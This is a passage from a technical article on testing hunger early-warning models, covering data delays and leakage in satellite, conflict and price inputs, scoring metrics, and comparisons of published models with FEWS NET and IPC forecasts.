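Satellites measure how green the land is, or how much usable sunlight its plants absorb. They pass over most places daily, but cloud often hides the ground. Data producers therefore keep the best reading from each window of several days, then fit a smooth curve through these readings to remove false dips caused by leftover cloud. The curve at a past date is constrained by readings before and after it, but the newest date has only earlier readings, so one bad or missing image can make the end of the curve very inaccurate.

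The Joint Research Centre's current vegetation dataset deals with this by issuing six successive versions of each value. Seguini, Klisch and colleagues (2026), in *Global near real-time 500 m 10 d FPAR dataset*, describe a first estimate within a day or two of the end of each ten-day period, four updates at ten-day intervals, and a final value 90 days after the first. The EU's Copernicus land service uses a similar scheme, described in HYGEOS's *New CLMS global vegetation properties products*. It publishes a first estimate within 48 hours and consolidated values after one, two and six further ten-day periods.

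Producers also limit the first estimate. In the Joint Research Centre's method, if the curve implies a faster change than that place has shown at that time of year in the past, the software reduces the change to the historical limit. If there has been no clear image for 40 days, it adds the average seasonal change to the last reliable value. Seguini and colleagues found that these limits made first estimates considerably more accurate but left them slightly too high on average. In a sudden drought, the limits may understate the change, because the true change may be faster than any in the record.

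The first satellite estimates of vegetation greenness can differ greatly from the final values. *Near real-time vegetation anomaly detection with MODIS NDVI* (Meroni, Fasbender and colleagues, 2019) recreated what users would have seen between 2003 and 2016 at sample points around the world and compared it with the final data. The comparison used anomalies, which express how green a place is relative to the same time in other years. The first estimate was off by 20 percentile points on average, so a field that was really at the 10th percentile, which is clearly poor, could easily appear at the 30th, which an analyst would call normal. This error was four to five times that of the estimate issued 40 days later. The first estimate explained only about 20% of the variation in the final anomaly, while the later one explained over 50%.

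Detecting poor growth was harder still. With a threshold at about the 16th percentile, the first estimate detected 40% of the cases that the final data later confirmed. This rose to 54% when Meroni and colleagues compared the first estimate with final values from past years instead of past first estimates. Accuracy roughly doubled after two updates, or 20 days. Errors were largest in cloudy regions, and cloud cover alone explained 32% of the variation in error between places.

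At the onset of the late 2010 drought in the Horn of Africa, the first estimates, in late September, showed too much above-normal vegetation in southeastern Ethiopia and northern Somalia and too little damage in southern Somalia. By late November, the estimates looked much like the final maps. The data were therefore least reliable early in the drought, when a warning would have been most useful.

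These figures are for individual points about one kilometre across, each over one ten-day period. Averages over a growing season contain mostly older, more accurate values, so errors in the newest values affect a model that uses them much less. But averaging over time delays the signal of a new drought, so the modeller has to trade early detection against noise.

### Conflict records and prices that someone fills in later

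ACLED, a project that compiles reports of political violence, is a standard source for conflict data. It updates most regions weekly and some locations daily, but what a user can see depends on the account. ACLED's *Data export tool user guide* specifies that users with research access get individual events with a 12-month lag. Partner organisations get them weekly, according to ACLED's list of access levels, and anyone can get recent totals by week and province. A university could therefore build a model on last year's district events and be unable to run it this month. A ministry without a partner account could have the same problem if an agency with one hands over its model.

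A database that is updated weekly can still be missing many recent events. More than half of violent events in Africa reach the database within two weeks, but the delay varies with the type of event, the number of deaths and the place. Suppose a district has a steady ten violent events a week. On 10 June the database may hold six of the ten from the last week of May and three of the ten from the first week of June, so violence appears to be falling. Anyone who downloads the data a year later will see ten for both weeks.

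Some gaps last much longer. ACLED warns that its Afghanistan data since April 2025 lack reports from a partner that tracks violence against civilians, which has lowered the count of such events. It plans to add the missing reports in a future release. ACLED receives some Brazilian data one to three months late. Its running log, *Data update*, lists changes in both directions, such as a new source that improved coverage of Cameroon's Far North and corrections that reduced the number of armed clashes in Brazil.

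Models often fill gaps in price data. The World Bank's *Monthly food price estimates by product and market* describes its Real Time Prices as a weekly updated combination of prices collected in markets and machine-learning estimates where collectors have none. The Guatemala file dated 18 May 2026 ran to the start of May. The 24 March 2026 version of the full dataset, published under the same title by Andrée (2023), covered 3,277 markets in 40 countries to the start of March.

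The series are attractive as model inputs because they look prompt and complete, but their older values can contain information from later dates. For example, in a file produced in 2024, the estimate for a market that closed during fighting in 2015 can reflect prices gathered after the market reopened. A forecaster in 2015 would have had a cruder estimate or none. Shifting the series by a month does not remove the later information.

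### A forecast issued on 10 June for September

The calendar below applies these schedules to a forecast issued on 10 June 2026 for conditions in September. The careless test pairs the June row of a monthly dataset with the September outcome, which researchers commonly call a three-month lead.

| Input | Latest data on 10 June | What a careless test would use |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall (CHIRPS) | Final to April, preliminary for 1 May to 5 June | Final data for all of June, published after 20 July |
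| Weather (ERA5) | Final to about March, preliminary to about 5 June | Final data for all of June, published around the start of September |
| Vegetation (Joint Research Centre) | First estimate for 21–31 May, final values only to late February | Final values for late June, published in late September |
| Food prices (World Bank) | May, partly measured and partly estimated | June prices, with gaps estimated from later data |
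| Conflict events (ACLED), partner account | Early June, with recent weeks incomplete | All June events, including those added months later |
| Conflict events (ACLED), research account | June 2025 | All June 2026 events |
| FEWS NET phase | February outlook, with monthly updates | June phase, published later in June or after |
| IPC/CH phase | The last published analysis, often several months old | The phase later assigned to June |
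| Crop yield | The last harvest whose figure the ministry has published | The 2026 harvest |
| GDP growth | 2024 | 2025 or 2026 |

For vegetation, the careless test uses values based partly on satellite images from the month being predicted. The latest images have little effect on the result, but those from July have more.

The hunger classification changes the test most. The forecast has a lead time of nearly twelve weeks, but the last full FEWS NET outlook is from February, seven months before the period to forecast. This delay also affects the persistence baseline, which forecasts that the latest known state will continue. The baseline carries June's phase forward three months in the careless test, but in real use it carries February's forward seven, adjusted for any updates. A team that gives its model realistic delays has to give the baseline the same ones, or the comparison will be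 unfair to the model.

The September forecast could also use a weather forecast for the days after 10 June. The Climate Hazards Center's *More about Early Estimates* describes maps that combine final CHIRPS data, preliminary data for the latest weeks and a rainfall forecast for the next 15 to 16 days. To test this on past seasons, the modeller needs the weather forecasts issued at the time, because using the rain that later fell would assume a perfect forecast.

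### Leakage in the November 2026 study

Machefer and colleagues forecast crises from public data covering 80 countries, and they match dates more carefully than a simple merge of the datasets would. They pair each record with GDP growth from two years earlier and with the previous year's INFORM Risk Index, a yearly rating of each country's exposure to humanitarian crises. A record from June 2022 therefore gets the 2021 rating. They train each model only on records from before the test period.

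However, the researchers fill gaps in the price and GDP series and standardise these series over the whole dataset, not separately within each training period. They acknowledge that the filled values may contain information observed after the prediction date, but expect the effect to be minor because the gaps are short and the series change smoothly.

Filling gaps in a price series can leak future data into a test. Suppose collectors recorded a maize price of 100 in February and 160 in June, with nothing in between. The study joins known values with a straight line, which gives 115 in March, 130 in April and 145 in May. A test forecast dated 10 June would use the May value of 145, but that value depends on the June price, which had not been recorded by then. The last measured price available was February's 100. Where a series starts late, the study also copies the first known value backwards,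 which gives earlier records a price that was not yet known on their dates.

Standardising leaks through the average. A standardised price shows how many standard deviations a price lies above its mean. Suppose a market's price had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 up to 2015, and large rises after 2020 brought the figures for the whole series to 120 and 30. A price of 115 in 2015 then scores

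$$\frac{115-100}{10}=+1.5 \quad\text{with the data up to 2015, and}\quad \frac{115-120}{30}\approx-0.2 \quad\text{with the whole series.}$$

The price looks alarming against the data available in 2015 but ordinary against the whole series. This matters because the influence of food prices on the model's forecasts rises sharply above 1.5 standard deviations. Using the whole series could raise or lower the test score, and it is hard to predict which. The low standardized price hides a real warning from the model, but it also gives the model information that prices would later go much higher.

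The researchers expected a minor effect, which is reasonable for most months in most markets but less so for the months just before a crisis, when prices stop changing smoothly. The food price level was also the most influential input in the model. It comes from a World Bank series that already contained machine-learning estimates when the team downloaded the file in December 2024, so those estimates may have included later information before the team filled any gaps.

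The displacement data may leak more future information. The study matches yearly national totals of displaced people to records from the same country and year, and its paper mentions no lag. These totals include the number of people living in displacement at the end of the year, so a January 2023 record for Sudan would then count people who fled the war that broke out that April. The conflict inputs together made up about 13% of the model's reliance on its data, and the number of people displaced by conflict was the most influential of them. Any leak therefore probably has a limited effect on the overall score, but the effect would be concentrated in countries where a war was about to start, where an aid agency would most want to trust the forecasts.

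A smaller leak comes from an index that counts each area's disasters before 2020 and applies that count to every year. In a test on 2012, the count would therefore include disasters from 2013 to 2019, but in a test on 2023 it would include only past disasters.

Vegetation data are less of a concern than the previous figures suggest. The study averages a year of ten-day values, with weights that fall linearly from 1 for the newest to 1/36 for the oldest. If crops grew all year, the newest value would have about 5% of the total weight and the latest four together about 21%. The study doesn't specify which of the six successive estimates it used, but even if it used final values throughout, most of the average would come from values that were already final on the forecast date. A short growing season would raise the share of the recent values, because the study also gives more weight to periods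 when crops are growing.

### Rebuilding the data as they stood

The remedy is mostly a matter of keeping files, and a team can start it long before it has a good model.

1. List every input with its producer, its release schedule and the account the team will have when the forecast is running. Record the latest date by which the data have arrived in practice, because a feed that usually takes two days may sometimes take ten.
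2. On every forecast date, save each input exactly as downloaded, with the date in the file name, and never overwrite it. Keep the producer's version labels too. ECMWF, for example, marks final ERA5 data with a 1 and preliminary data with a 5, as ECMWF's *ERA5 CDS requests which return a mixture of ERA5 and ERA5T data* explains, and a single download can contain both.
3. Write one program that takes a forecast date and builds the model's inputs from the files saved by that date. Use it both for tests on the past and for the live forecast.
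4. Inside that program, fill gaps only from earlier values and compute averages and standard deviations only from data up to the forecast date. In the maize example, May would get February's 100, along with a note that the price is three months old.
5. For years before the archive begins, impose the delay artificially. If an input has a latency of $L$ days, a forecast issued on day $d$ may use only periods that ended by day $d-L$.
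6. Check for leaks by deleting all raw data from after a past forecast date and rebuilding the inputs for that date. If any input changes, it was using the future.

The final check catches interpolation and standardising over the whole series, but it misses revised values because they are stored under the original date. Imposing a delay has the same weakness, since it removes late data but leaves the remaining values in their corrected form.

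For vegetation, hindcasting is a good substitute. Meroni and colleagues reran the smoothing for each past date without the later images, and Seguini and colleagues did the same for the newer dataset back to 2000. The Joint Research Centre publishes all six estimates for its newer satellite series, which starts in 2018, but only the final values for the older series. The other estimates for the older series are available on request, and they are worth requesting because a modeller who uses only the public files will train on final values for the early years.

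Rainfall and conflict data need rougher methods. After saving preliminary and final CHIRPS files for a year or two, a team can measure how far they differ in each district and add errors of that size to older rainfall data. For ACLED, the team can compare weekly downloads to estimate what share of events appears in each week after they occur. For each past forecast date, it can then remove the share of recent events that would not yet have appeared. Removing events at random will understate the effect of reporting delays if the most remote or deadly attacks take longest to appear, so the team should estimate the shares separately by region and type of event.

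The model should also be trained on the kind of data it will receive in use. A model trained on final vegetation values will give too much weight to the noisy first estimates. Agencies must also choose which kind of data to use for historical averages. Most, including FEWS NET and WFP, compare the latest estimate with final values from past years, while Kenya's drought authority compares it with past estimates of the same age. Meroni and colleagues found that Kenya's method gave smaller errors and almost no bias on two of the three anomaly measures they tested, so it suits district averages, but the usual method caught more cases of poor growth. Kenya's method requires keeping every version of the archive, which is another reason to start saving files early.

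### What the delays cost

Few studies measure how much accuracy a model loses when it gets only the data that existed on the forecast date. Machefer and colleagues tested part of this by removing the last known hunger classification from the inputs. The F1 score, which combines the share of crises a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by up to 20 points when they used only records with complete data. On a larger dataset, with models that can handle missing values, no measure fell by more than 7 points.

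An old classification is better than none, so using a February map in June should reduce accuracy less than having no previous classification. But the average loss includes areas whose phase hardly ever changes, which a model can identify from inputs such as a country's risk index, without any recent classification. The loss may be larger in the districts that move into crisis, where the latest map is also most likely to be out of date.

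The loss from delayed data also depends on lead time. In the Kenyan study of child wasting, the latest measurements improved forecasts six months ahead far less than forecasts one month ahead. A two-month delay in those measurements would therefore remove much of their benefit for a short-range forecast but make little difference to a long-range one.

For vegetation, the published figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that the final value for one place and one ten-day period explains 30% of the variation in some later outcome, such as yield. If the errors in the first estimate have nothing to do with that outcome, the first estimate explains about

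$$0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.06$$

or 6% of it, and the estimate issued 40 days later explains at least 15%. A test on final values would report the 30%. Averages over a season and a district would narrow the gap considerably.

A team can measure how much accuracy it loses to data delays by running the same test twice, once on the complete archive and once with every delay in place. It can then restore the inputs one at a time to see which delay reduces accuracy the most. If it is the delay in conflict data, a partner account with ACLED may be worth negotiating. If it is the delay in the hunger classification, a small monthly household survey might help more than a better algorithm. The score with every delay in place is the one to give to the forecast's users.

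## Testing the model against the forecasts already in use

A useful test of a new hunger forecasting model runs it as an agency would and shows whether it beats both forecasts its users already have. These are the latest published map, which anyone can carry forward unchanged, and the projections that FEWS NET and the IPC publish with it.

### A test that copies real use

The modeller picks a forecast date in the past, trains the model on what people knew by then, forecasts the next period and compares the forecast with the outcome. Then the modeller moves the date forward, adds the new outcomes to the training data and repeats the process. This is a rolling test. For a model that forecasts FEWS NET's classifications three months ahead, three steps might look like this:

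| Forecast issued | Latest outcome in the training data | Date of the inputs paired with it | Period forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July 2021 | June 2021 | March 2021 | October 2021 |
| Mid-November 2021 | October 2021 | July 2021 | February 2022 |
| Mid-March 2022 | February 2022 | November 2021 | June 2022 |

For a three-month forecast, each training example pairs one month's inputs with the outcome three months later. A model issuing a forecast on day $d$ with lead time $h$ can train on the pair $(x_s, y_{s+h})$ only if $y_{s+h}$ was published by day $d$. At a nine-month lead, even the newest example has inputs at least nine months old, so the model has no example yet of how a war last winter affected hunger nine months later. To avoid leakage, each step should also use the input versions that existed on the forecast date.

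Researchers sometimes shuffle all the records and hold back a random fifth for testing. If a district was in Crisis in February, June and October 2017, and the shuffle puts June in the test set and the other two months in the training set, the model only has to fill in a month between two known values. Neighbouring districts cause the same problem. If a drought pushes 60 adjacent districts into Crisis and the model trains on 48 of them, it can classify the other 12 correctly from their neighbours without having forecast the drought. In live use, October's map isn't available in June, so a high score on this test is little evidence of how well the model will forecast.

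The choice of cut-off can also make a test misleading. Most models produce a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as a forecast of Crisis. Suppose a small country has 50 test records, five of them crises, and a model ranks them at random. There is a one-in-ten chance that a crisis ranks first. If it does, a researcher who then sets the cut-off just below that record can report that every alarm was right, but the same cut-off would do no better than chance on the next forecast date. Researchers should choose cut-offs, model settings and inputs using only data from periods before the one under test.

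A rolling test also scores the model over many periods, which shows how much its performance varies from one to the next. A single test period may contain only one drought.

### Scoring a forecast for 100 districts

In a hypothetical set of 100 districts, 20 are in Crisis today. Over the next three months, 6 more enter Crisis and 2 leave it. The persistence baseline forecasts that the same 20 will be in Crisis. It is wrong about the 8 districts that change and right about the other 92, so its accuracy, the share of correct forecasts, is 92%.

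Model A makes the same forecast except that it correctly predicts one of the six onsets, which raises its accuracy to 93%. Model B correctly predicts four of the six but also forecasts Crisis in six districts that stay out of it. Its accuracy is 90%, the lowest of the three, although it is the only one that gives much warning of new crises.

Precision and recall make the difference visible. Precision is the share of a model's crisis forecasts that are right, and recall is the share of actual crises that it forecasts:

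$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{crises forecast correctly}}{\text{all crisis forecasts}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{crises forecast correctly}}{\text{all actual crises}}$$

The F1 score combines them, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Persistence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 93% | 90% |
| Precision, all crises | 18 of 20 (90%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
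| Recall, all crises | 18 of 24 (75%) | 19 of 24 (79%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| F1, all crises | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Onsets caught | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Onset alarms that were right | No alarms | 1 of 1 | 4 of 10 |

Even F1 obscures how well a model predicts onsets, because 18 of the 24 crises were already shown on the map. Model B catches three more onsets than model A but raises six more false alarms, so it is the better model for anyone who thinks a missed crisis is more than twice as bad as a false alarm.

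PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, avoids the choice of a cut-off. It ranks districts from highest to lowest risk and averages precision as the cut-off falls and recall rises. A random ranking scores about the share of districts in Crisis, here 0.24. Persistence can also serve as a crude ranking, with the 20 districts now in Crisis first and the other 80 tied behind them. The first group gives 75% recall at 90% precision, and the rest of the recall comes at 24% precision:

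$$0.75 \times 0.90 + 0.25 \times 0.24 = 0.735$$

A model could therefore beat a random ranking by nearly 50 points and still know nothing except the last map.

The Brier score judges the probabilities themselves. If $p_i$ is the forecast probability of Crisis in district $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if Crisis follows and 0 if not, then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

and lower is better. Persistence states only 0% or 100%, so its eight errors cost it 0.080. Now let it state how often a district's status lasts: 90% for districts in Crisis and 7.5% for the rest. Its score improves to 0.074, although it still can't tell which district will change. If models A and B also state probabilities that match the observed frequencies, they score 0.065 and 0.061. Model B comes out best, because its low accuracy came from raising the alarm at a 40% risk.

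### The record to beat

FEWS NET's forecasts are the best studied. Backer and Billing (2021), in *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*, checked its projections for 25 African countries from 2009 to 2020 and found them 84% accurate. Accuracy fell sharply as hunger became more severe, and when the projections were wrong, they tended to forecast a worse phase than FEWS NET later assigned. *Five levels of famine prevention* reports that accuracy was only 29% for Phase 5 (famine) and suggests this may be because a famine forecast can prompt aid that prevents the famine. Backer and Billing also report that the pattern they found appears connected to differences in humanitarian response, along with climate and conflict.

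In *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (2024), Bertetti and colleagues evaluated projections for 24 African countries and Yemen from 2016 onwards. They compared each near-term projection with the classification in the next outlook, about four months later, and also scored three rules that need no analyst.

| Forecast | Areas in the correct phase |
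|---|---|
| FEWS NET's near-term projection | 78% |
| Same phase as in the last outlook | 76% |
| Worse of the phases in the last two outlooks | 74% |
| Same phase as in the same season a year earlier | 67% |

The analysts got 22 of 100 areas wrong, and the simplest rule, copying the last map, got 24 wrong. That is a small gain in accuracy for a lot of work, but copying the map can never warn of an onset. Model B shows how a forecast can be less accurate and still more useful.

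The 84% and the 78% are hard to compare because the two studies cover different years and count places differently. Backer and Billing divided Africa into grid cells, so a large area with one kind of farming counts many times. Bertetti and colleagues counted each combination of district and livelihood zone once, whatever its size or population.

Checking FEWS NET's projections against its own later classifications gives its analysts an advantage over any model, because an analyst who projected Crisis in February may be influenced by that projection when classifying the same area in June. The IPC's later assessments are also an imperfect check on its projections. UC Santa Barbara's EDGE Lab reports that the projections are not systematically higher or lower than the assessments. But if the assessments undercount hungry people, as the *Nature Food* study found, the projections undercount them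 too.

Average accuracy across countries is a poor target for a new model because accuracy varies so much between them. FEWS NET's forecasts were about 92% accurate in Uganda and Cameroon, 60% in South Sudan and 57% in Somalia, so a model that is 80% accurate would be less accurate than the existing forecasts in Uganda and much more accurate in Somalia. Uganda is in Phase 1 most of the time, so a forecast of Phase 1 is usually right. In Somalia, accuracy in the second half of 2019 was among the lowest on record, because heavy rain and floods followed a long drought that analysts had expected to continue. The largest overall drop in accuracy came in mid-2020, when analysts overestimated how quickly COVID-19 would worsen hunger and projected Emergency in parts of Yemen and Sudan where it did not occur.

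### Earlier models that challenged the analysts

Few model builders compared their work with FEWS NET directly. Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues did so in *Predicting Food‐Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning* (2024). They trained their model on 2009–2019 data for 213 administrative units in Kenya, Somalia and Ethiopia and tested it on 2019–2022. They compared it with FEWS NET's outlooks, with persistence and with a seasonal rule that forecasts each unit's average for that month. They also withheld the latest classification from the persistence forecast at lead times where it would not yet have existed.

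The model matched FEWS NET in herding and mixed areas, but FEWS NET was clearly better in crop-farming areas. The table shows how many of the 153 onsets in the test period each forecaster predicted up to three months ahead.

| Livelihood | Onsets | Caught by the model | Caught by FEWS NET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | 96 | About 20% | Similar |
| Herding and farming | 22 | 20–50% | Similar |
| Crop farming | 35 | None | Over 25%, up to 65% |

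Busker and colleagues suggest that the model failed in crop-farming areas partly because they had no reliable yield data. FEWS NET's analysts also had crop monitoring, soil moisture forecasts and seasonal rain forecasts.

The model's false alarm rate was about 5% in the herding and mixed areas, lower than FEWS NET's. This rate is the share of cases without an onset in which the model forecast one, so it looks small when onsets are rare. With 82 units in the herding zone and about ten test dates, there would have been roughly 720 cases without an onset and some 36 false alarms, compared with 19 correct ones. Only about one alarm in three would then have been right. However, the scoring counted a forecast as wrong if it placed an onset one period too early, although an aid agency might welcome the extra time.

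The model also missed the crisis in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, after war broke out there in November 2020. The war was clear in the conflict data three months before the crisis appeared in FEWS NET's classifications. But it was the largest conflict in the 2009–2022 record, so the training data contained nothing like it, and some big attacks in those data had preceded falling hunger. Even the best-designed test on past data covers only the kinds of crisis that have already happened. The model would probably also score somewhat lower in live use because the producers of its soil moisture data update them only once a year.

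For *Predicting food crises using news streams* (2023), Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger searched 11.2 million English-language articles for phrases linked to hunger, such as "failed rains" or "coup". They measured how often articles about each district mentioned 167 of these phrases and fed the results to a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. A later article, *Reading between the lines* by Balashankar, Zimmer and colleagues, describes the approach as achieving "46% higher accuracy compared to existing systems".

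The 46% in the original paper comes from a different comparison. The researchers defined an outbreak as at least two consecutive periods in Phase 3 or worse after a period in Phase 2 or better. They adjusted each model so that 80% of its outbreak forecasts were right, then counted how many of the 1,852 outbreaks it predicted.

| Forecast | Precision | Outbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET's analysts | 71% | 51% |
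| Model with rainfall, prices, conflict and similar data | 80% | 1,145 (62%) |
| Model with news | 80% | 1,432 (77%) |
| Model with both | 80% | 1,677 (91%) |

The full model caught 46% more outbreaks than the researchers' own model without news, which no agency was using. Its lead over the analysts was larger, with 91% of outbreaks caught compared with their 51%, so the comparison in the later article is wrong but the gain is not exaggerated. The full model also caught 43 of the 48 outbreaks that reached Phase 4 or 5.

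The comparison with the analysts has weaknesses, though. The researchers tried cut-offs in steps of 0.001 of a phase and report the result at 80% precision. They appear to have chosen the cut-offs on the same outcomes they used for scoring, while the analysts' projections had no cut-off to adjust.

The rule for declaring an outbreak probably helps the models as well. It requires a low forecast for the quarter before the outbreak and high forecasts for the outbreak quarter and the quarter after. By the paper's formulas, a three-month forecast for the quarter after uses the actual phase in the outbreak quarter. If the model predicted a rise that never came, this last forecast can drop, and the false alarm is then not counted. By then, an agency would already have had to decide whether to send food. Forecasts from further ahead would avoid the problem. The researchers made some, but do not mention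 them when describing the rule.

They report a root mean square error of 0.19 for the analysts, a measure of typical error size that gives large errors more weight. If this error is in whole phases, the analysts were wrong less than 4% of the time, while Bertetti and colleagues found them wrong 22% of the time. The scale or the data must differ, so readers cannot compare these errors with those of other studies. The main results also lack a persistence baseline, although every model in the paper takes the last six classifications as inputs.

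Balashankar and colleagues plan to publish weekly district forecasts for 78 low-income countries, with support from Google.org. If they keep dated copies, anyone can check the forecasts without worrying about how the researchers chose the cut-offs.

### The November 2026 study

Machefer and colleagues ran the broadest test so far. Their input data cover 80 countries from 2007 to 2024, of which 28 have hunger classifications from FEWS NET and 49 have them from the IPC and Cadre Harmonisé. The country results cover 22 and 34 countries, respectively. They trained separate models on each set of classifications to forecast 3, 6 and 9 months ahead.

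The rolling test used four-month windows, each long enough to contain a FEWS NET outlook. The training data started with at least 12 months and grew with each step. Within each training period, three further four-month windows were set aside for choosing inputs and model settings, so those choices did not use data from the test window.

They also reported results separately for areas whose status changed at some point in the record. This matters because an area that is always in Crisis, or never, is easy for any method to predict. The table gives average scores for the changing areas at a three-month lead. HistXGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. TabPFN is a neural network that its developers trained in advance to make predictions from tables. Both can handle missing data.

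| Labels | Forecast | PR-AUC | Brier score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPC/CH | TabPFN | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| IPC/CH | HistXGBoost | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| IPC/CH | Persistence | 0.53 (random ranking) | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| FEWS NET | TabPFN | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| FEWS NET | HistXGBoost | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| FEWS NET | Persistence | 0.39 (random ranking) | 0.20 | 0.74 |

On IPC/CH labels, the models score higher than persistence on every measure. On FEWS NET labels, persistence has the higher F1, although the paper's main text describes the models as having a smaller F1 gain there. Across all areas with FEWS NET labels, TabPFN and persistence are both 90% accurate, and HistXGBoost is 87% accurate.

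The gains in the other two columns need adjusting. The headline gain of 15 to 50 points of PR-AUC over a "no-skill" baseline is measured against random ranking, because persistence gives no probabilities to rank by. If persistence is treated as a crude ranking, as in the 100-district example, the F1 scores and crisis rates in the table imply a PR-AUC of about 0.7 for IPC/CH and 0.65 for FEWS NET. The best model's lead would then shrink from 34 and 45 points to somewhat under 20 in each case, which is still substantial.

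The Brier scores flatter the models too, as Machefer and colleagues acknowledge, because persistence has to state 0% or 100%. Suppose persistence is wrong a fraction $e$ of the time and states its forecast with probability $1-e$ instead of certainty. Its Brier score falls from $e$ to

$$e(1-e)^2 + (1-e)e^2 = e(1-e)$$

With FEWS NET labels, the last map's score falls from 0.20 to 0.16, which is better than HistXGBoost's 0.17 but worse than TabPFN's 0.14. With IPC/CH labels, it falls from 0.26 to 0.19, and both models still score better. TabPFN therefore seems to add information to the last map under either system, but the case for HistXGBoost on FEWS NET labels is weak. Across all FEWS NET areas, the researchers found no significant difference between the Brier scores of HistXGBoost and persistence.

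Scores barely changed between forecasts made three and nine months ahead. Removing the last known classification lowered scores relatively little for the models that tolerate missing data, which is useful for countries where assessments have stopped. The steady scores suggest that much of the models' skill lies in recognising places that are chronically hungry, since knowledge of recent events should help less at nine months than at three.

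### Why the same model looks good in one country and bad in another

The country results support this reading. HistXGBoost's PR-AUC was high where crises were common and low where they were rare, and this relationship was especially strong for IPC/CH labels. Nigeria had more than 11,000 test records but a PR-AUC of only 0.429. Afghanistan scored 0.963 with IPC/CH labels and 0.404 with FEWS NET labels. The last column below gives the Brier score from always forecasting the country's average crisis rate in the test data, which nobody could have known exactly in advance.

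| Country and labels | Records in Crisis | PR-AUC | Model's Brier score | Brier score of the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, IPC/CH | 90.7% | 0.963 | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| Afghanistan, FEWS NET | 29.3% | 0.404 | 0.290 | 0.207 |
| Nigeria, IPC/CH | 9.2% | 0.429 | 0.091 | 0.084 |
| Nigeria, FEWS NET | 6.5% | 0.691 | 0.046 | 0.061 |

The model's score of 0.963 for Afghanistan is weak evidence of skill, because over 90% of the country's IPC/CH records are in Crisis and a random ranking would score about 0.907. Its F1 of 0.953 is almost the same as the 0.951 a forecaster would get by predicting a crisis in every district every time. With FEWS NET labels, the model's Brier scores for Afghanistan (0.290) and Somalia (0.265) are both worse than the 0.25 that comes from forecasting a 50% chance of crisis every time.

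Machefer and colleagues attribute the Afghan gap to the labels' different time spans. The IPC/CH record begins in 2017, when crises were frequent, and the FEWS NET record begins in 2011. They conclude that performance depends on how common crises are, not on the classification system. The results for Nigeria and Kenya don't fit that explanation. In Nigeria, crises are rarer in the FEWS NET record, yet the model does far better on it, with a PR-AUC of 0.691 and a Brier score well below that of always forecasting the average crisis rate. In Kenya, the PR-AUC is 0.807 on FEWS NET labels, where 9% of records are in Crisis, and 0.636 on IPC/CH labels, where 32% are. The two systems may differ in how predictable their classifications are, perhaps because crises in one record stay in the same districts for longer.

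The pooled scores, 0.876 and 0.885, are higher than the scores for most individual countries. Pooled scores also count how well a model ranks Yemen above Burundi, which donors can do without a model. A donor dividing food among Nigerian districts needs the score for Nigeria.

In a separate analysis of which inputs the models relied on, the researchers trained HistXGBoost on data from before January 2023 and tested it on data from then through May 2024. PR-AUC was 0.72 for FEWS NET and 0.80 for IPC/CH, well below the pooled scores from the rolling test. The model went up to 17 months without retraining, and the period and mix of countries also differed, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these differences. The lower scores are still a warning for an agency that plans to retrain once a year.

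### Emergencies and onsets

Machefer and colleagues also tried to forecast Emergency or worse, and escalation, which includes both onsets and the worsening of existing crises. PR-AUC and F1 passed 0.5 only for the forecast of Crisis, so they confined the rest of the study to that target. They attribute the poor results for the other two to the rarity of those events. In the typical test window, 1% to 4% of records were Emergencies and 2% to 5% were escalations.

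New crises are rare, which makes them hard to predict, but the test was also harder than live use would be because the researchers left the last known classification out of the model's inputs. An onset is a change from the current state, so without that classification the model has to estimate both a district's current state and its future one. A fairer trial would include the last known classification and score the model only on districts not already in Crisis. The study does not report such a trial, so its strong scores for Crisis do not show how many new crises the model would predict.

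### Baselines and outside tests in other studies

As in hunger forecasting, models for pests, plant diseases and drought are often not tested against simple forecasts. *AI-Enabled Predictive Pipelines for Early Warning of Agricultural Pests, Plant Diseases, and Drought* (2026) reviews 72 studies of these hazards published since 2000. Only 57% compared their model with persistence, which assumes that current conditions will continue, and 39% with climatology, the usual conditions for the time of year. Where a study omits one of these comparisons, readers cannot tell whether its model is more accurate than that simple forecast.

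Only 38% of the studies produced probabilities, and 21% gave evidence that these were calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time. An agency that wants to release money when risk reaches a given level needs that evidence.

Only 24% of the studies tested their model in a region outside the one that supplied the training data. Rolling tests do not show how a model performs in a new region, because the model usually trains on earlier years from the same countries it forecasts. A ministry whose country has few past classifications needs a test in which the modeller leaves one country out of the training data, forecasts it, and repeats this for each country in turn. The Horn of Africa results suggest leaving out whole livelihood zones as well, since a model that works for herders may miss every onset among farmers.

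## Forecasting a harvest during the growing season

The Horn of Africa model that missed every new crisis among crop farmers had no reliable yield data, which its builders thought was part of the reason. A yield forecast could supply some of the missing information. In Malawi, according to FEWS NET (2026), the rains last from October to March and the main maize harvest usually runs from April to August. A good forecast in January or February would give the government two or three months to arrange imports before the harvest begins.

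### Building a yield model

A yield model learns from a table with one row per district per year, which pairs the official yield with data on that season's weather and vegetation. Yields also drift over the years, usually upwards, as farmers get better seed and more fertiliser. The modeller has to separate this drift from the effect of the season. If $y_{r,t}$ is the yield of district $r$ in year $t$, then

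$$y_{r,t} = T_r(t) + a_{r,t}$$

where $T_r(t)$ is the district's long-term trend and $a_{r,t}$, the anomaly, is how far the year departs from it. Suppose the trend was 1.6 tonnes per hectare in 2010 and 2.0 in 2024. A harvest of 1.8 tonnes was then 12.5% above trend in 2010 but 10% below it in 2024.

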